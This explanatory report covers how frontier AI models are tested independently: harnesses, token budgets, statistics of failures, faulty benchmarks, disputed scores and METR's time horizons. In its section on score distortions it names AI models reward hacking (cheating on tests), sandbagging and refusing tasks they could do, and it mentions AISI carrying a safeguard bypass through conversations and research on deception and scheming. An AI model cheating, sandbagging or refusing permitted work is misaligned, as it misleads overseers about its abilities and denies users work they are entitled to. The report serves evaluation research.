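# Independent Testing of Frontier AI Models: Methods, Findings and Limits

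## What a test of an AI model measures, and who runs it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The companies that develop them test them and publish the scores. Independent testers, including government institutes, non-profit research groups and security firms, also test them, and their results can differ considerably from the developers'. In spring 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published scores indicating that its V4 Pro model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests and found V4 Pro about level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old (*Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, 2026).

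Both results could be right, because DeepSeek and CAISI chose different sets of tests. A score only describes how a model did on particular tasks, with particular software around it and a particular amount of effort, and changing any of these changes the score.

### From task to score

Until a few years ago, most tests of language models worked like written exams, in which the model answered questions and someone marked the answers. Many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) still work this way. But current models can use tools, keep track of a job over many steps and recover from mistakes, as OpenAI noted in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). So testers increasingly run agent tests, in which the model has to complete a task on a computer.

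An agent test gives the model a task and a safe place to do it, usually a sealed-off virtual machine. In "capture the flag", a common cybersecurity format, the tester hides a string of text in a target system, and the model has to break in and find it. In PortBench, a private software test that CAISI built, the model has to rewrite a working command-line program in a different programming language.

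A language model on its own only produces text, so the tester runs it through a harness. This software gives the model its instructions and tools, runs the commands it writes, returns the results to it, and controls when to retry or stop. In ReAct, a simple and popular design, the model reasons, acts, looks at the result and repeats. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 with the ReAct harness included in Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

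The harness sounds like plumbing, but it can matter as much as the model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared the best models in a minimal harness with the best available combination of model and harness on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software engineering problems. In late 2024 the better harness raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, a new model in a minimal harness did not even catch up with the previous generation's best agent. (AISI's later tests showed the gap closing, though it could not tell whether harnesses had stopped mattering or the benchmark had simply become too easy.)

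Testers also set a token budget, which caps how many tokens a model may use in one attempt. Tokens are the small chunks of text that models read and write. CAISI allowed a million tokens, by its own weighted count, on PortBench and its capture-the-flag tasks, and 500,000 on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. It warned that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, harness and budget.

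The effect of a larger token budget depends on the model and the task. On one of AISI's simulated company networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a much larger budget made almost no difference for one model on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks. That model regularly ran out of tokens, but it may have been using them without getting any closer to a solution. Running out therefore doesn't show that a model would do better with more tokens, and testers have to try several budgets to find out.

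Models also vary from one attempt to the next, so testers repeat each task and must decide how to score the results. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, used three attempts per task and reported both the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded and the share on which all three did. The two shares can differ widely. If a model has a 50% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once on 87.5% of tasks but all three times on only 12.5%. The first figure matters when an attacker can try again, and the second when a business wants to hand over its bookkeeping.

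The last step is scoring, which is easy in capture the flag because the model either found the string or did not. Open-ended work needs a rubric, and testers often have another language model apply it, after checking that model's marks against those of human experts. Some tests also give partial credit for reaching milestones, so that testers can see when a model is close to gaining an ability.

### Three kinds of claim

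OpenAI's playbook distinguishes three kinds of claim that a test can support: that a model has some capability, that its safeguards hold, or that one model outperforms another. Each kind needs a different setup, and much confusion comes from treating a test built for one as evidence for another.

To test a capability, such as whether a model can take over a company network at all, the tester should give the model the best tools, harness and budget that a capable user would plausibly use. Getting a model to show the most it can do is called elicitation, and a single feature can change the result. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's cyber ranges (simulated networks for testing attacks) when the harness condensed the earlier parts of a long session so that the model kept the context it needed. A tester who left that feature out would have underestimated the model.

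To compare models, testers have to keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, along with the harness or a small set of harnesses chosen in advance. Otherwise a difference in scores might come from the setups rather than the models. METR, a non-profit that estimates how long a task AI agents can complete, works this way. When it expanded its tasks and moved to new testing software, it re-tested models under the new setup. However, a shared harness may suit one model better than another, and may not show the full ability of either.

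Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitors and access rules meant to stop people misusing a model. Testing them requires an attacker, whose necessary skill depends on the claim being tested. If a developer says that its safeguards will stop an expert, a few hundred simple prompts prove very little; the tester needs experts, time, and whatever software those experts would write for themselves. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, its team built a harness that carried one successful bypass through entire conversations. OpenAI adds that an attacker with an unrealistically large budget will make a problem look more likely or more severe than it is.

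OpenAI has a stake in how outsiders test its models, and it asks them to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. But most of its advice would tend to raise estimates of what its models can do, including their dangerous abilities, which makes the advice easier to trust.

The playbook does not cover claims about what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to misbehave. These claims are important, and a footnote acknowledges the omission. In testing them, realism is a bigger problem than effort. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) separates whether a test measures the intended property from whether the test setting resembles real use. A capture-the-flag task can look artificial and still demonstrate hacking skill, but artificiality is a bigger problem for a test of honesty if the model can tell that it is being tested.

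### Why a failure proves less than a success

If a model breaks into a test network without cheating, the test shows that it can break into that network, but a failure shows only that this setup did not bring out the ability.

Part of the problem is luck. Suppose a model has some fixed probability p of completing a task, and its runs are independent. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is (1 − p)^10. For a model that succeeds one time in twenty, that comes to about 60%, so a tester who runs it ten times will more often than not see nothing at all. How large could p be? To find the highest value that ten straight failures leave open at 95% confidence, set (1 − p)^10 equal to 0.05 and solve:

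p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Zero successes in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate as high as about 26%. A hundred straight failures would lower that limit to about 3%, and 299 would lower it to just below 1%.

AISI normally ran each task ten times for the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Averages over many tasks are much more reliable than the result on any single task, but a dangerous ability may well show up in only one. Low success rates can also matter, because someone who can pay for a hundred attempts with a model that works 5% of the time has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. This is why OpenAI wants testers to report the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate. At $100 per run, a success with that model costs $2,000 on average, which might be a lot or a little depending on what the success is worth.

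More runs reduce the effect of luck but don't fix a poor setup, because all of those 299 failures could come from the same unsuitable harness. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the ways it tries to get more out of a model: improving prompts, changing settings, fine-tuning the model (training it further on the kind of task being tested), getting around safeguards, and building a better harness. AISI rarely gets to do all of this. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it acknowledged that it may be underestimating what models can do, since it often has no access to fine-tuning, does not use the maximum amount of computation, and does not always build a custom harness. A score that is still rising as the tester adds effort is a lower bound on what the model can do.

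Tests of AI models sometimes run into obstacles unrelated to the model. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which an agent built a simple breathing-exercise app and submitted it to Apple's App Store. The researchers encountered four incidental bottlenecks that they did not consider shortcomings of the agent. They noted that an ordinary benchmark might have counted these against it.

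Elicitation overstates a model's ability if the tester tunes the prompts and harness on the same tasks that later produce the score, so AISI keeps one set of tasks for tuning and another for testing.

When testers attack a model's safeguards, one success proves that a weakness exists, but a month of failed attempts shows only that those testers did not find one with the time and tools they had. This asymmetry works against the developer, because testing cannot prove that the safeguards have no weaknesses.

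### What distorts a score

All of this assumes that a success was a real success and a failure a real failure. OpenAI lists five hazards that can break that assumption:

- Cheating, also known as reward hacking, is gaining a score by exploiting the test or breaking its rules instead of doing the task.
- Refusals distort a score when the model declines tasks that it could have completed.
- Contamination means that the test tasks or their answers were in the training data, or that the model can look them up during the test.
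- Broken tasks have some defect, such as a missing file, a wrong answer key or a solution left where the model can read it, that makes the result meaningless.
- Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test.

Cheating and contamination raise scores, refusals and sandbagging lower them, and broken tasks can do either. These errors can be large, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from cheating, and the estimate dropped to about 6 hours.

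Testers usually guard against contamination by keeping the test private. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for businesses and governments, did this with DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with CAISI. Its head of policy told FedScoop, in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they get good at the test without getting equally good at the subject. But outsiders can't check a private test for broken tasks, so readers have to trust that the tester did.

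### Who the testers are, and who pays them

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government organisation founded in 2023. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

CAISI, its American counterpart, also began as an AI Safety Institute. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Department of Commerce. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but most of its published tests carry the older initials. Developers give it early access voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, when the centre had already completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft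 and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The centre doesn't need an agreement to test open-weight models, which anyone can download. It finished its assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, about three weeks after the model came out.

A publicly funded tester is not necessarily neutral on everything. The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* includes testing for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, assessing the systems of America's adversaries, and working to ensure US dominance of international standards. The last two duties are relevant to the centre's DeepSeek results, but CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks beforehand, which limits how far it could have picked tests to suit a conclusion.

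METR gets most of its funding from donations by foundations and individuals. AISI is among its supporters, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and turns down donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses a significant quantity of free tokens from the companies whose models it tests. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, listed free model access among the reasons the organisation is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

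Epoch AI is a research group that runs benchmarks and tracks trends in AI. Most of its money comes from grants and donations, but Epoch AI's *Support us* also discloses funding from and contracts with government agencies and AI companies, including Google. It built a mathematics benchmark in partnership with OpenAI.

The remaining testers are specialists. Apollo Research looks for deception and scheming, where a model pursues aims that it conceals. Irregular, a security company, tests hacking ability, and Gray Swan, also a company, specialises in attacks on safeguards. Developers can be their paying clients. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which cites work by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, that it offers all its outside assessors compensation, in cash or free use of its models, and that some decline. No payment depends on the result,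 but a tester that hopes for another contract still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, and OpenAI reviews what its assessors publish.

### Why bring in outsiders?

AISI values outside testing mainly for its independence, including the freedom to choose which risks to examine. A developer that tests its own model decides both what counts as a problem and whether the model has it. AISI also wants governments to understand what AI developments are coming, and it can draw on national security expertise that a company lacks. METR's reasons are more urgent. It thinks humanity could lose control of advanced AI systems, possibly too fast to respond once the danger is obvious, and it wants the world to have early warnings and a way to verify what developers do about the risk.

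Developers give some of the same reasons for outside testing, in a cooler tone. OpenAI mentions blind spots and "self-confirmation", the tendency to find what one expected, and says openly that it wants to build trust. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, describes three jobs for outsiders: checking the developer's own work, testing its safety claims by different methods, and supplying expertise or staff that the developer lacks. These jobs provide very different amounts of independence. An outsider brought in as extra staff may do excellent work without ever questioning the developer's conclusions.

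Having outsiders check a developer's test is sometimes more realistic than having them run their own. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous the model could become if someone deliberately retrained it for harm. The test required large training runs that few organisations outside the big developers could carry out, so OpenAI ran them itself and asked outsiders to criticise the method. It changed the procedure in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others.

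None of the testers certifies that a model is safe. AISI wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science was too new to support confident assurances that a system is safe. The Frontier Model Forum said in August 2025 that few organisations could do this work rigorously and securely, and that their results were hard to compare without common technical standards.

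## Checking published benchmark scores

The simplest way to check a developer's score is to run the same benchmark again. Epoch AI did this with the best model it had tested from each of eight developers, using GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported 85.7% and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. None of the eight differences between the published and measured scores was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

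A check like this can only catch large exaggerations. Epoch AI's scores had standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, so a developer could have added roughly four to six points to its score without being detected. One of the eight published scores came from a third party, because Mistral had published none of its own. Of the other seven, six were slightly higher than Epoch AI's, and the average gap was about one point. That could be slight exaggeration or chance, and seven models are too few to tell.

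Most published scores are probably accurate records of what happened when the developer ran the test, but they can still mislead. Contamination or broken tasks may have distorted them, and the developer may have used a favourable harness, or run several versions and published the best result. An average can also hide how often a model gets a question right on one try and wrong on the next. When an outsider reports a lower score, the outsider may have failed to elicit the model's full ability.

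### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each comes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and is a real issue that a human programmer has already fixed. The model gets the description of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Hidden tests then check that the problem is gone and that nothing else broke. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench to remove bad ones. AI developers soon made it a standard part of their launch announcements.

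OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

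The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required a detail missing from the description. One test accepted only solutions containing a function called `get_annotation`, so a programmer who fixed the problem correctly but chose another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. One problem described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests covered three.

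The 59.4% figure is easy to misread as the error rate of the whole benchmark. OpenAI deliberately picked problems that a strong model struggled with, which is where faults of this kind should pile up. The faulty problems number about 82, or 16% of the 500. That is still well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI had estimated earlier. The audit also left out the other 362 problems, some of which may have the opposite fault of accepting bad code. (Passing the tests does not mean that a project's maintainers would accept the code, a gap that METR (2026) investigated.)

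If all 82 faulty problems were impossible, no model could honestly score more than about 84%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not ask for. GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter in its written reasoning and placed it in roughly the right release of the software. It had apparently learned about the real fix in training.

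To find out how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the answers and 15 turns per problem to get details from each model. Because GPT-5 could have given the answers away in its questions, another model checked the worst cases for leaks. All three models that GPT-5 questioned reproduced either the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini did so after seeing only a problem's ID number.

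This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the problems. It doesn't show how many points they gained. In the simplest case, a model recalls the answers to a share *c* of the tasks and solves the rest at its honest rate *p*:

score = *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*

If a model can solve 60% of the tasks without recalling any answers, recalling a tenth of the answers raises its score to 64%. Nobody has published a reliable value of *c*, the share of answers recalled, for SWE-bench Verified. It could differ between models, which would also distort comparisons between them.

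So an 80% score on this benchmark could be too high because of contamination, or too low because of unfair tests. Rerunning the benchmark would not help, since an outsider would be using the same tasks on the same contaminated model. Epoch AI published its own review in September 2026, and its *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### The replacements had problems too

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way. Less than five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracted the recommendation, estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

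OpenAI first ran an automated filter on the 731 public tasks, which flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents then investigated these by running the tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final decision, marking 200 as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and marked 249 as broken. Neither group looked at the tasks that had passed the filter, so the true number could be higher.

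The best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks. Even on the lower count of broken ones, only 72.6% of the tasks were sound, so the best model must have passed more than a quarter of the broken tasks. Some of those had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. In others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or memorized it in training. Removing the broken tasks from the total and assuming the model failed them all therefore doesn't correct a score.

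Private benchmarks can be faulty too. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, written and vetted by expert mathematicians and nearly all unpublished. In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The count rose after humans checked them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch AI's posts, reports that scores rose after the update and the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. The old version was therefore mostly reliable for seeing which model was ahead, but not for judging how much mathematics a model could do.

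Many of these faults probably came to light in 2026 because AI models had become good enough to do much of the searching, which takes an expert hours for a single research-level problem or large piece of software. The same progress has made faults matter more. When the best models solved 20% of the tasks, a fault in one task out of six hardly affected the results, but when scores are near the top of the scale, such faults can account for most of the remaining failures.

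Epoch AI now also grades other people's benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported one batch of results in October. Epoch AI graded one benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed", and did not have enough information to grade another four. The ungraded benchmarks are also a concern, because people may be relying on benchmarks that a specialist reviewer cannot assess. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard should have an "audit trail" with audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset.

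### The o3 dispute

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports that most rival models scored around 2% at the time. After OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch AI tested it and got a score of about 10%.

This looked bad for OpenAI, especially since it had commissioned and owned 300 of the questions and had the solutions to all but 50 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Having the solutions doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them, but outsiders had no easy way to rule that out.

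The gap between the scores had more ordinary explanations. The results OpenAI published in December also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's, according to a report carried by BusinessGhana. OpenAI's research chief had said at the launch that the higher score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model did far more computation per problem. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might also have used a better harness or a different set of problems. OpenAI may have used a set of 180, while Epoch AI used a later set of 290.

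The different selection of problems probably can't explain the gap alone. A quarter of the 180 problems in the earlier set is 45. If the later set included all of the earlier one, solving only those 45 would still have given o3 a score of 15.5%. Chance is also a poor explanation, because the gap is about four standard errors. The most likely causes are therefore computation and the harness.

Epoch AI's 10% was the better guide for someone deciding whether to use the o3 that went on sale, and OpenAI's headline figure was too high for that purpose. But 10% understated what the technology could do regardless of cost. OpenAI had published both numbers, but the larger one got the attention.

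### One model, 62.7% or 99.9%

A dispute over ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 was easier to settle because the same independent tester ran both setups. The benchmark consists of small puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to explore to work out the rules and the goal before winning. A model that completes a game scores higher if it uses fewer actions relative to human players.

ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, used a deliberately plain harness for every model. In July, OpenAI criticised this harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), pointing out that it threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to figure out the game afresh each time. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI made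 its own version that kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. With this version, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

When GPT-6 Astra came out, ARC Prize tested it both ways. Its "Standard" harness lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The "Provider Adapter" uses the memory features that the developer built for its model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on its semi-private games:

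| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better with the adapter at no reasoning effort than without it at maximum effort. The best adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000. So 62.7% is clearly too low an estimate of what Astra can do, as OpenAI said. The settings are ordinary features that any paying programmer can switch on.

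ARC Prize has a reasonable defence of the plain harness. The harness gives every model the same conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a truly general intelligence should be able to keep its own notes. But the harness may disadvantage a model trained to rely on its earlier private reasoning more than one that habitually writes everything down.

The comparison that spread after the launch was more misleading than either score alone. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement over Sol. TNW also mentions that a harness made by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to completing every level. A near-perfect score with a good harness therefore doesn't prove a lead over rivals,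 which might do just as well with a good harness of their own.

ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels. This seems like the right approach, and it takes little effort compared with arguing about which harness is fair.

### When the outsider gets it wrong

Test setup also affects scores on other benchmarks, though usually by less than in the ARC-AGI-3 case. Epoch AI found that changing the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. In February 2026 it overhauled its own setup for that benchmark, including the harness and the token limits, and scores improved significantly, so its earlier figures had evidently been too low.

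The company hosting a model can also lower its score. Many testers reach open-weight models through hosting companies, which run the models on their own computers and charge for access. When Epoch AI sent the same GPQA questions to the same models at different hosts, the scores varied. Some hosts cut answers short or returned empty ones, and others refused requests because too many had arrived. One ignored the setting for reasoning effort, so low, medium and high effort all gave the same result. Epoch AI deliberately counted errors as wrong answers in this experiment to see how much they could lower scores. It normally fixes them before publishing a score, but a less careful tester might not notice them.

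This affected newer models more than established ones, which is a problem because people want results within the first few days after a release. An early independent score well below the developer's is weak evidence that the developer exaggerated until the tester has ruled out such faults.

### Choosing the best result

A developer can also get a flattering score by testing several times and publishing only the best result. Suppose it tests ten equally good versions of a model on a benchmark with a standard error of two points. Even with no cheating on any run, the highest of the ten scores will on average be about three points above the versions' true level. An outsider who retests that version should therefore expect a lower score.

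The website Chatbot Arena ranked models using votes from people who compared answers from two unnamed models and chose the one they preferred. Critics complained in 2025 that, among other things, large developers could test several private variants there and publish only the best result. Smaller developers had fewer chances to do the same.

Meta's Llama 4 became the best-known case. Critics accused Meta of publishing results from an internal version that differed from the one people could download. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had fudged the results, according to TNW. Weak outside testing does not explain this case. Visitors to the site may have sincerely preferred the model they saw, but their votes could not measure the quality of the downloadable model.

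Scores can change after publication. TNW, citing Fortune's comparison of archived pages, reports that OpenAI altered five figures in its GPT-6 Astra launch post. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The FrontierMath score of a competing model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. OpenAI attributed variation of a few points to differences between model versions, harnesses and runs. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy called the changes "benchmaxxing", which means re-running tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI thought late changes were routine but wanted companies to say what they had changed.

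The edits did not all favour OpenAI, and the public record can't establish motive. Readers would have less to dispute if developers published all their runs and settings. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) complains that developers often give very little information about the harness, prompts or tools behind coding scores, even when they present the scores side by side.

### Right once, or right every time

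Even a clean, fairly run benchmark usually reports an average, and an average says little about consistency. Suppose a model has probability *p* of getting a task right on each try, and the tries are independent. There are three natural ways to score it:

- Success on one try, written pass@1, has probability *p*.
- Success on at least one of *k* tries, written pass@*k*, has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.
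- Success on all *k* tries, written pass^*k*, has probability *p*^*k*.

A model that is right 97% of the time is practically certain to succeed at least once in four tries. Its chance of succeeding on all four is 0.97^4, or 0.885, so there is a more than 11% chance that it fails at least once.

Real models' mistakes, however, tend to cluster on particular tasks. Suppose two models both score 97% on one try, but the first has a 3% chance of failing any task on each try, while the second always fails the same 3% of tasks. Over four tries, the first would pass all four on 88.5% of tasks and the second on 97%. A user could learn to avoid the tasks the second model fails, but the first model's mistakes could occur on any task.

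Google DeepMind built a benchmark around this problem in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) describes 544 easy questions, some with pictures, grouped into 136 families of one original question and three close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. A model gets full credit for a family only if it succeeds consistently across repeated runs and across the variants.

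Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five got 96% to 98% right on a single try and solved 100% of the families when one success in four tries was enough. When every try had to succeed, they averaged 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%). The difference between the lenient and strict scores was 7.6 points for the most consistent of the 18 models and 80.1 points for the least consistent.

The best models solved every family at least once, so their failures look more like inconsistency than a complete lack of ability. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text.

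The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five existing models had failed it at least once in four tries. They also wanted failures to be surprising, and took inspiration from mistakes that had spread on social media. This selection makes the exam good at finding lapses, but it will produce far more of them than everyday use, so the exam's figures do not estimate how often a model will get an ordinary easy question wrong.

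It also matters that Google made this exam and chose the questions, because its own models were among the 18 tested. Google holds the roughly 80% of questions that are not public. However, there is no obvious sign that it favoured itself. No Google model came first (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). The top score, 92.4%, belonged to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The selection may even have worked against Google, since two of the five models used to pick out difficult questions were its own and only one was OpenAI's, and newer models from the same developer might share some of the old weaknesses.

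Testers and developers need to trust each other less if the questions are hidden from the developer and the model is hidden from the tester. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot of roughly this approach, using cryptographically secure environments for private benchmarks. In principle, such a setup can stop a developer from collecting the questions while it runs the test, but it does not ensure that the questions are good.

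### Guessing when it does not know

A model that doesn't know the answer to a question can decline or give a wrong answer. Accuracy scores count both as failures, although a confident wrong answer usually does more damage. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, therefore reports a separate "hallucination rate" on its test of factual knowledge. The rate is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it did not get right.

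In Artificial Analysis's tests from October and November 2026, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort. It was 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. TNW reported a rate of 51% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for the model it replaced.

The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining when it doesn't give a correct answer, so a high rate does not necessarily mean that the model gives many wrong answers. On 100 questions, a model that gets 80 right, answers 10 wrongly and declines 10 has a rate of 50%. A model that gets 40 right, answers 20 wrongly and declines 40 has a rate of only 33%, even though it gives twice as many wrong answers. The rate therefore needs to appear next to the number of correct answers.

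OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra in its launch post, while Artificial Analysis reported 51%. The two figures need not contradict each other, since the questions were different and OpenAI may have calculated its rate as a share of all answers instead of only the failures. It is hard to say more, because OpenAI published too little about its internal hallucination test. Reuel and Hardy found that the system card did not even give the number of questions.

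## Tasks timed against human experts

A score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified means something very different from 80% on FrontierMath, and once models get near the top of either benchmark, the scores stop showing progress. METR instead measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 update, puts an early version of GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, at 5 hours 20 minutes.

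METR's chart of these horizons has become one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) say in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that it helped build support for slowing down AI development. The individual numbers are much less certain than they look on the chart.

### How METR calculates a horizon

METR starts with tasks that software can mark. Version 1.1 of its suite has 228 of them, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person less than a minute and the longest about 30 hours.

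Next, METR pays people to do the tasks as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, who generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. About four people typically attempt each task. METR ignores failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable measurement and relies mainly on an expert's estimate.

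METR's staff then choose a harness for the model and use a small set of practice tasks to find and fix any obvious problems. They run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set, and check the results for cheating and for runs that didn't have enough tokens. This takes at least a week or two.

Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success, *p*, from the human time, *t*:

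p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, the human time *t* at which *p* is one half, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are (h/t)^b, so each doubling of human time divides the odds by the same factor. This is logistic regression on the logarithm of human time. METR fits *h* and *b* to each model's results, giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar ones.

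The same curve also provides an 80% horizon. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so (h/t)^b must equal 4, which gives:

t = h · (1/4)^(1/b)

METR reported both horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, using the earlier suite of 170 tasks. The 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, or 162 minutes, and the 80% horizon was about 30 minutes. From the ratio between them one can recover the slope:

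b = ln 4 / ln(162/30) ≈ 0.82

With that slope, the curve predicts about 95% success on a five-minute task and 29% on an eight-hour task. It would put the 99% horizon at around 36 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

The 80% figure is also less reliable than it looks. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) explained that a curve with only two adjustable numbers cannot fit its top and bottom separately. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max improved only on long tasks, so that *h* rose to 200 minutes and the curve flattened to a *b* of 0.7, its 80% horizon would fall to about 28 minutes, even though the model had not become worse at any task. METR said that a more flexible curve would be better, but that it had wanted a method that was easy to understand, and that the 80% horizon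 had been something of an afterthought.

### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, measured by how long they take people. It does not mean that the model can work alone for two hours. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

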